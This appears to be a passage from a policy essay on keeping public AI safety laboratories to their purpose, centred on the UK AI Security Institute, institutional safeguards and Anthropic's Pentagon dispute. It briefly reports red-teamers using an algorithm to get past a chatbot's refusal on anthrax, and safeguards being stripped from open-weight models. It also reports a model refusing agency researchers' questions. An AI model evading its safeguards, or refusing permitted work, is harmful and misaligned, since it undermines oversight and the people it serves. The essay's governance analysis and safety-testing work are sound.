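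The grants also suggest that the institute's agenda is not purely about security. Its Alignment Project announced its first 60 projects in February 2026, with £27 million in total funding, according to the AI Security Institute. If all that money went to the first group, the average grant would be £450,000. The institute's separate Challenge Fund for AI security research has £5 million and pays at most £200,000 per project, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. The larger fund is therefore for alignment, the subject a defence ministry would find least useful. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, told the Scottish news site Digit that highly capable misaligned systems "could act in ways beyond our ability to control" (Greenberg reported the launch).

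The institute also continued its work on persuasion, and *Science* published its large experiments on how chatbots change people's minds. The exclusion of bias therefore looks like a deliberate political decision rather than the first of several cuts to research on society.

### A cyber evaluation from 2026

Much of the institute's work serves both safety and security. In May 2026, a New York Times reporter watched four of its experts try to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. They asked for the ingredients in various ways and, when the chatbot refused, used an algorithm they had written, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

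In an evaluation of hacking skills published the same year, the AI Security Institute compared leading open-weight models with closed models, which companies run on their own computers. It measured each open model's lag as the time between its release and the release of closed models that performed about as well. Two recent Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, lagged by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models through most of 2025.

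For a safety researcher, the lag between closed and downloadable models shows how long a company's safeguards remain useful. Suppose a company releases a closed model in January that is good at hacking but blocks dangerous requests. On these figures, people will be able to download an equally skilled model between May and August and remove its safeguards. Software companies and hospitals have until then to fix the weaknesses such a model could find. A security service would draw the same conclusion, so it would also want to know the lag.

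The best closed models are American and the two open ones are Chinese, so an official who thinks in terms of a race could also use the lag as a rough estimate of America's lead over China in cyber capability. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a shrinking lead makes the leader cut its precautions. The British institute published the result as a warning about how quickly dangerous skills spread, whereas the American commerce secretary had used his centre's DeepSeek comparison to warn people against foreign AI.

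The estimate shares a weakness with other cyber tests. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) summarises a July briefing in which the institute argued that results depend on how much computing the testers allow each model. If the stronger model would keep improving with more computing and the weaker one would not, a test with a low computing limit makes the lag look shorter than it is.

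### Whether the institute has drifted

The AI Security Institute's stated purpose has barely changed. It still describes its mission as giving governments "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI".

The institute also still publishes, unlike the American centre. In December 2025 it released its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the report described early signs of abilities linked to autonomy, but only in controlled experiments. No model in the tests had behaved harmfully of its own accord. The institute's willingness to publish this reassuring finding gives its later warnings more weight.

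The measures used to judge the institute's success are mixed. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) named the *Trends Report* as the institute's key achievement of the year, and Narayan has told Parliament about the many weaknesses its tests had found in models. Neither measures national advantage. But the only indicator DSIT tracks for its goal of trustworthy technology is the share of adults who report harmful content online, which would not change if the institute stopped studying loss of control.

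DSIT's accounts give one total for the institute, so outsiders cannot see how its spending is split between alignment and work on weapons and crime. The alignment fund's £27 million, part of which came from companies and foundations, is equivalent to about a ninth of the institute's four-year budget.

Of the signs of drift, the institute's reporting line has changed most. An encyclopedia entry, *AI Security Institute*, lists Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, as interim director in early 2026. By the autumn Henry de Zoete, a civilian who had advised an earlier prime minister on AI, was running it jointly with Nate Burnikell. In November the government's website placed the institute in the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister, while the institute's own site still placed it in DSIT. The American centre has also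 moved closer to the head of government, but that move was accompanied by public silence.

The British institute has drifted a little, but not toward a national-security capability goal. Kyle's removal of bias research was a small but lasting redirection. The rest of the original programme survived, and its alignment work grew.

### Why Britain's institute fared better

The institute differs most plainly from the American centre in its funding. DSIT has budgeted £240 million for it over the four years to 2030, or £60 million a year, about eight times what the American centre gets. When Kyle added a crime team, the director could pay for it without closing something else, which the American centre could not easily do on its flat budget. The government promised another £120 million in the October 2026 Budget, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI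 risks*. Spread over the same four years, that would raise the institute's funding to £90 million a year.

Political backing is harder to measure, but the institute has now served three prime ministers from two parties. Rishi Sunak, a Conservative, founded it, and Labour kept both the institute and its chair, Ian Hogarth, after winning power in 2024. No incoming government has treated it as its opponents' project, as the Trump administration did with the American institute.

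In late November 2026 the institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, wrote in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, though they were "highly uncertain". They said current safety techniques had "significant limitations", with no reliable evidence that they would be adequate for much more capable systems (The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes the letter). Burnham asked the institute to publish the letter and announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the institute will also draft international standards for the G20 group of large economies. The letter is the best evidence that the renaming did not remove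 loss of control from the agenda. However, the warning also suits the institute, which gains staff and money if ministers are worried.

Hiring from AI companies may also protect the work. Irving and the chief technology officer, Jade Leung, both used to work at OpenAI. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the institute with attracting technical talent to government at lower salaries than companies pay. People who took a pay cut to study alignment could easily leave if a minister ended that research. But the American institute had Paul Christiano, and it published test results until 2026, so neither good staff nor open publication was enough to protect the work there. Good staff and open publication may result from stable backing as much as they cause it.

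Britain also has no national champion among the leading AI companies. Google DeepMind is based in London, but an American company owns it. British ministers therefore have less reason to play down faults in leading models or advertise faults in rival ones. However, they do want the companies' investment. When Kyle announced the institute's new name, he also announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services, and some of the companies whose models the institute tests help fund the Alignment Project.

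The second premise of the redirection argument applies while a rival seems close, and Britain is too far from the frontier of AI development to have a rival in that sense. Britain's record is good evidence that a security label need not drive out safety research, but its position makes that record poor evidence of how the United States or China would treat a laboratory that could help them win.

### Money for capability

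Britain has given the job of building AI to bodies other than the AI Security Institute. The Sovereign AI unit invests in British AI companies and tries to make the country less dependent on foreign suppliers. The government promised it up to £500 million in 2025 and added £140 million in the October Budget, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). *Budget Bytes* (2026), from the technology trade association techUK, reports that £60 million of the new money is for physical and industrial AI and £80 million is for buying research from British companies.

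| Recipient | Earlier commitment | October 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | £240m | £120m | £360m |
| Sovereign AI unit | Up to £500m | £140m | Up to £640m |
| Shared AI computing for researchers | £1,000m | None listed | £1,000m |

The institute's share of this £2 billion is 18%. The figure is rough because the commitments may run over different periods and some of the researchers who use the shared computers will be working on safety. It also leaves out £1.6 billion that UKRI, the main public funder of research, plans to spend on AI over four years, according to an official announcement republished by UKPOL. Adding that sum might count some money twice, because it includes work UKRI does on DSIT's behalf. With or without it, the British state spends several times as much on making AI more capable or more widely used as on its safety institute.

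techUK counts more than £415 million for AI security in the October Budget, about three times the new money for Sovereign AI. Most of this will go to bodies other than the institute, including £100 million for a new AI biosecurity laboratory and £60 million for a cyber defence system. The Budget also included £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate AI agents that go out of control. These new bodies could relieve the institute of security work and leave it freer to study alignment, but they could also compete with it for the few people who know how to test frontier models.

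Ministers present the two kinds of spending as one policy. "We cannot afford to rely entirely on technology built overseas," Narayan says in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). He wants independence rather than a lead over rivals, though the first goal might turn into the second as the UK's AI industry grows stronger.

### What could still change

The institute has no legal power to make a company share a model. In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had reviewed them. An American official told Politico that "they're American companies", according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. Anthropic had already released Claude Mythos 5.1 that month without letting anyone outside the United States test it, although the institute had tested OpenAI's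 GPT-6 Astra. The White House withdrew its request after 17 days, following lobbying by Narayan, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. Rivalry between states can therefore stop safety tests in a country that is not racing, even if the government that funds them has made no such decision.

A British minister could do more lasting damage. The institute is part of a government department, and Kyle changed its name and scope with a speech and a press release. Burnham could change them again, or move the alignment money elsewhere. His interest in AI is recent, and the subject had seemed "largely peripheral" to him when he took office in July, according to the *Financial Times*, as quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*. The next general election is due by August 2029, before the institute's four-year budget runs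 out.

Some well-meant proposals would also pull the institute away from its purpose. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want it to help build a British industry that tests and certifies AI, which the government thinks could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030. They admit that this would need a political decision to widen the institute's remit. They also advise it not to become a research funder, though it already gives grants for alignment research. If ministers followed both recommendations, the institute would have an industry to promote and less reason to fund research that no customer has asked for.

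## Safeguards that might hold a public lab to its purpose

The fourth premise of the redirection argument, that no charter holds, is false as worded, because CERN's charter has kept the laboratory out of military work for more than 70 years. A weaker version, that the charters governments would accept fail when funders badly want to break them, is harder to judge. CERN is evidence against it only if someone strongly wanted the laboratory to do military work.

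### A charter that excludes military work

Under Article II of its convention, CERN does fundamental research, has "no concern with work for military requirements" and must publish its results or make them generally available. A funder can't simply order the laboratory to do military work, because every member state would have to accept an amendment in writing. The duty to publish also makes it difficult to shift the laboratory toward such work quietly, because weapons research loses much of its value once rivals have read it.

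CERN's convention may have kept the lab to its purpose because its wording is plain, because so many governments would have had to agree to change it, or because particle physics has little military use. Comparing CERN with the European Space Agency (ESA) helps to separate these explanations. ESA's convention limits it to "exclusively peaceful purposes", and ESA belongs to more than 20 states, but armies have many uses for satellites. In November 2025 its members gave it a clear mandate for defence work for the first time, and about €1.2 billion for a programme that armed forces will also use. They did not change the convention, but interpreted "peaceful" to include non-aggressive defence.

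ESA's treaty and its many member states did not keep it out of defence once those members wanted it there. The comparison with CERN is imperfect because "peaceful" is looser than CERN's wording, and ESA's members agreed on the change together after Russia invaded Ukraine. Still, it suggests that CERN has stayed out of defence largely because of what it studies. Belfield (2024) argues in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that CERN is a poor model for the same reason, since its research has no significant military use, whereas frontier AI is arguably a vital strategic asset.

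Founders who copied Article II for an AI laboratory would also have to decide whether it ruled out weapons tests the army had asked for. They would have to exempt dangerous findings from the duty to publish.

### A law that limits ministers

The ARIA Act 2022 establishes in law the independence of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds risky research with large potential benefits. ARIA's programme directors choose the projects. Ministers can rewrite the AI Security Institute's remit on their own, but they need Parliament to change ARIA's.

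Under an exception in section 5 of the Act, the secretary can give ARIA directions in the interests of national security. According to the redirection argument, a government would act on those very grounds. Parliament exempted ARIA from freedom of information law, so outsiders might never learn of a direction. Ministers also set its grant, and from February 2032 they can dissolve it by regulation, without a new act.

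ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, which started with £59 million and has Bengio as its scientific director, is a small test of the arrangement. Its researchers want to build a "gatekeeper" that would let an AI system act, for example to balance a power grid, only if there is a mathematical proof that the action stays within limits people have set. ARIA planned to give £18 million to one new organisation for the machine-learning part. In late 2025 it dropped that plan and put more effort into the mathematical tools, because commercial models were improving faster than it had expected.

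The programme changed its methods for a technical reason and kept its purpose, which is how the Act was meant to work. It has not yet had to resist a minister who wanted it to do something else. It also has no frontier model that a minister might want, although armed forces would like software they can prove reliable.

### Protecting the director from dismissal

The founders of an American public lab could once have modeled it on the independent commissions, whose members the president could dismiss only for a stated cause such as neglect of duty. President Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission, without citing such a cause. On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled for him 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter*, overruling a 1935 precedent. The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so he must be able to remove the officials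 who use it.

Whether this covers a laboratory depends on what counts as executive power. The justices declined to define the term fully, but they held that an agency uses executive power when it carries out a mandate from Congress against private parties, for example by making binding rules or suing companies. The testing programme in Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would do so, because it would fine companies that refused to take part. Congress could shield the programme's head from the energy secretary, but probably not from the president.

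A laboratory that only did research would have a better case for independence. The justices left room for agencies that hold no executive power, and wrote that Congress may create independent ones to help with its own functions. Congress could therefore try to set up a safety laboratory as its own scientific adviser, with a director the president could not fire. The US Institute of Peace is a discouraging example, however. Congress founded it in 1984 as an independent nonprofit, and it regulates nobody. Trump dismissed most of its board in March 2025. A judge ruled the takeover unlawful, but an appeals court let it stand while the case continued, because it thought promoting peace abroad was probably an exercise of executive power. Building frontier AI for the government would look at least as executive as promoting peace abroad.

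In a separate case on the same day, the justices let Federal Reserve governors keep their protection from removal because of the bank's "distinct historical tradition", which a new laboratory could not claim. They did not settle whether the president can directly remove more junior officials, but Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the opinion's language was exceptionally broad and could give Trump direct control over almost all federal employees.

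The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) lists tools that Congress still has. Congress can require Senate confirmation of board members, set a quorum, and require a supermajority for decisions.

The effect of these tools depends on whether the laboratory can train models when the board is empty. Suppose the law forbids a large training run until four of seven board members approve it. A president who dismissed the whole board would stop such runs until the Senate confirmed replacements. If the law instead let any run go ahead unless the board vetoed it, the same dismissals would leave no one to veto a run. Neither rule restrains the laboratory if the Senate confirms people who will approve anything.

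### Money, contractors and publication

Multi-year funding is meant to stop a government from steering a laboratory through its annual budget. Congress used this approach for public broadcasting from the 1970s, approving money for the Corporation for Public Broadcasting two years ahead so that politicians could not easily punish stations for programmes they disliked. In July 2025 Congress cancelled $1.1 billion it had already approved, and the corporation shut down.

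An endowment is harder to take back because the money has left the treasury. In 1961 the West German federal government and the state of Lower Saxony set up what is now the Volkswagen Foundation with proceeds from privatising the carmaker, and the foundation still chooses its own research grants. The main limit is the size of the endowment needed. At a payout of 4% a year, a laboratory that spends $100 million a year needs $2.5 billion, which a rich government could afford. Matching Anthropic's computing bill of about $40 billion a year would take $1 trillion. No government is likely to give that much, so a frontier laboratory would have to keep asking its funder for money.

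A government can also hire a contractor to run its laboratory, as the US Energy Department does for 16 of its 17 national laboratories. The contractor employs the director and staff, so a new administration cannot dismiss them directly. But the department sets the tasks, pays the bills and decides whether to renew the contract. Alvin Weinberg lost his job at Oak Ridge during the dispute over reactor safety even though a private contractor, Union Carbide, ran the laboratory.

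Publication rights protect against a funder who buries findings. A directive that President Reagan signed in 1985 leaves the results of federally funded basic research unrestricted unless the government classifies them. That exception is large, because the officials who might want to suppress a finding often belong to the same government that decides what to classify. Staff at the American testing centre seem to have had no right to publish, since their reports stopped without an announcement that the findings were secret. A laboratory could at least insist on publishing which models it tested and whether the developer fixed the faults, while withholding dangerous details.

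### Several governments as owners

In theory, no single government can change the course of a laboratory that has several owners. Belfield proposes that the United States, its allies and the leading technology companies build computing clusters and train frontier models together. He ranks this partnership against private and purely national projects on seven criteria. It ranks best on five, including safety and the risk of misuse, second on security and last on feasibility. The rankings are his own judgement, and he presents them as a contribution to an unsettled debate.

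Belfield expects Washington to make the decisions, because it would not accept being outvoted. Allies could object and, if that failed, leave. His model is the American-led F-35 fighter programme, whose partners share the cost and get limited access to the technology.

Such a partnership would make a secret redirection difficult, because a president would have to consult several governments, but it would do less to prevent an open one. The clusters would be in the United States, under the protection of American security agencies, so an ally that left would probably leave the models behind. The United States could also expel an ally, as it expelled Turkey from the F-35 programme in 2019 for buying a Russian air-defence system, even though Turkey made parts for the aircraft. The allies would have some leverage, since the Netherlands makes essential chip-making machines and Taiwan makes the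 chips. But Belfield considers a rival project without the United States a poor second choice for them, partly because the Asian allies rely on American protection.

Belfield also describes chips that would start a large training run only after every party had approved it cryptographically, which he compares to handing out vetoes. He suggests this as a way to stop smuggled chips from being useful, but in a joint laboratory it could also let one ally block the training of a model for a purpose it had not accepted. It would not affect models the laboratory had already trained, and the country hosting the chips might find a way around it.

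The partnership would have purposes besides safety from the start. Belfield sees it as an advantage that the United States and its allies would be the first to gain economically and strategically from advanced AI. He argues, as Aschenbrenner did, that a clear lead would leave time for safety.

### Seven features for a project in a race

Hastings-Woodhouse starts from the less hopeful assumption that the US government has already put all AGI development into one project. She proposes seven features to make that project less dangerous, drawing on semi-structured interviews with experts in AI safety and governance. She does not report the number of interviewees or how far they agreed, so the list is better read as an informed proposal than as an expert consensus.

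| Feature | What it would do | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Information escalation | Staff report dangerous abilities on a fixed schedule and in emergencies, and can dissent anonymously | Leaders hear the warning and carry on |
| Pause protocols | Any technician can halt a training run, and longer halts need senior approval | Staff fear for their careers |
| Board oversight | Experts with legal authority approve or block major steps | The president replaces the experts |
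| Audit and risk monitoring | Auditors check the precautions, and a separate team estimates the risk | The president dismisses the auditors, as Trump did with about 17 inspectors general in January 2025 |
| Geopolitics division | Analysts track rivals' real progress and plan for crises | Its parent department wants a different answer |
| Verification project | A national laboratory develops ways to check that states obey a treaty on AI | No rival will sign a treaty |
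| Automated research plan | The board limits how far AI systems may speed up the project's own research | The limits look too costly once a rival has none |

Several of these features already work elsewhere. Workers on a Toyota production line can stop it if they suspect a fault. At the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a three-person panel reviews technical objections from staff. However, AI developers lack Toyota's knowledge of what a faulty product looks like.

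The board matters most, because the other features mainly supply it with evidence. Before each major step, such as starting a training run or giving a model access to new systems, the technical team would have to present a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that the step is safe. The project could continue only if a supermajority of the board approved. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that researchers may not be able to write sound safety cases for very advanced models in time, and concludes that the project will probably have to pause.

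Legal authority alone may not be enough to make a public lab pause. In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board used its power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, the investors wanted him back, and he returned within five days. A government board would face pressure from a president instead of investors, and Hastings-Woodhouse admits that worry about rivals could sway the board's members too.

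Her board would judge technical safety and leave strategy to others, so it could properly approve a model for cyberattacks if the model did what its makers intended. The seven features could therefore protect safety work inside a race, but most would not stop the project from serving a national-security capability goal, which she expects it to have from the start.

The geopolitics division comes closest to addressing the reason for racing. Hastings-Woodhouse wants it separate from the people building AGI, so that nobody exaggerates a rival's progress to justify going faster. The Manhattan Project had no such body with the power to change its course when the German threat disappeared. She bases the division partly on the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, which studied long-term military trends. In March 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office closed and asked for a plan to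 rebuild it around his department's priorities.

### The right to refuse a use

A laboratory might also reserve the right to refuse particular uses of its models. The best recent test of such a right is Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The department wanted to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic objected to two of them, mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI After Court Upholds Supply Chain Risk*. After talks failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk in March 2026, a label that keeps a supplier's products out of defence contracts. He relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court.

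In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August, calling the government's conduct "unlawful retaliation", as Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. Her order left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude, as Popular AI (2026) stresses in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*. It blocked the wider punishment, which included telling military contractors not to do unrelated business with the company.

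On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. The majority asked only whether Hegseth's judgement was reasonable, according to the law firm Steptoe's summary, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The government showed that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had objected to a possible operation as a breach of its terms. The majority found it reasonable for officials to fear that people might die if a model refused to cooperate during a mission, and held that the law did not require bad intent by the company. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. At a hearing in May she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court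 arguments* (2026).

The D.C. Circuit majority concluded that the way Anthropic trained Claude could constrain military operations even if the company had no access to the model after delivery, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026). Teaching a model to refuse dangerous requests is ordinary safety work, but under this reasoning the result can count as a security risk, which would be a problem for any safety laboratory. Seventeen former national security officials made a similar complaint in October, warning that no company can keep a promise to develop AI safely if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes may lead to a designation, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

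The Pentagon has stopped using Claude. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case (Krumins and Ligon 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*), and the administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not announced a decision by late November, but Morse (2026) thinks it will probably grant the request (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). The California ruling stands for now.

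The government can also reasonably argue that elected officials should decide how a country fights, because they answer to voters for it. A company that can rule out lawful operations takes part of that decision from them. The argument is much stronger when the government owns the laboratory, because a public laboratory that refused its own ministry would have no obvious claim to be a private party punished by the state for its opinions.

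Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows the limits of refusal under fairly good conditions, because the Pentagon was its customer, not its founder, and Anthropic could continue on its other income after losing it. Even Judge Lin left the Pentagon free to stop buying from Anthropic, and a funder with the same freedom could close a laboratory that has no other income.

### Studying models or building them

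These safeguards work much better for a laboratory that only studies safety than for one that trains frontier models. A safety laboratory's budget is small enough for an endowment to cover. Because it would publish its results, a security agency would also gain little by taking it over. If its researchers found a better way to make models follow instructions, the army could read about it and use it without interrupting their work.

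A frontier laboratory cannot protect itself by publishing its models, because that would give them to criminals and rival states. It would have to keep them secret, which would make them worth seizing. It would also need a very large annual budget, secure buildings and probably help from intelligence agencies to prevent theft. Each of these would give the government another way to influence the laboratory.

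Studying only safety helps protect a laboratory from drift but leaves it dependent on others for models. AI companies, or the governments that regulate them, can cut off its access, as the White House briefly asked companies to do to the British institute. Its discoveries would also help only if the developers of the most dangerous systems used them, so the laboratory could keep to its purpose and still have no effect.

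Founders could try to get some of the benefits of both by giving the study laboratory a legal right to test companies' models. But the laboratory would then hold power over private parties, so after *Slaughter* the president could probably dismiss its head. Congress might avoid this by keeping the laboratory purely scientific and leaving enforcement to another agency, though that agency could decline to enforce.

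### What independence costs

A laboratory that politicians cannot redirect is also hard for them to correct. Its director might spend years on a mistaken theory of alignment, hide accidents, or decide that nobody else could be trusted with AGI and start racing to build it first. Milton Shaw used power given to him by the Atomic Energy Commission to neglect reactor safety research, and the commission's new chairman was able to take that research away from him. The chairman could not have done so if Shaw had had an endowment, protection from dismissal and a charter that 20 states had to amend.

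The majority in *Slaughter* made a general version of this argument. When officials answer to the president, the justices wrote, people know "whom to blame—and whom to fire". They added that officials who escape the president's control often come under greater control by Congress. A safety laboratory that Congress had protected from the White House might therefore answer to the committee that sets its budget. The 2024 proposal for an AGI race came from commissioners who answer to Congress.

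Founders can reduce the conflict by making the laboratory easy to stop but hard to repurpose. In Hastings-Woodhouse's project, one worried technician can halt a training run, but the project needs the board's approval to resume after a serious alarm. A laboratory owned by several governments could have a similar rule, under which any one government could suspend its work but all would have to approve a military task.

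A government that can suspend a laboratory can threaten to do so unless the staff take on different work. The threat would be weaker if the owners had to delete the laboratory's models on closing it, because a government that wanted those models would lose them too. But then a single frightened or hostile owner could destroy years of safety research.
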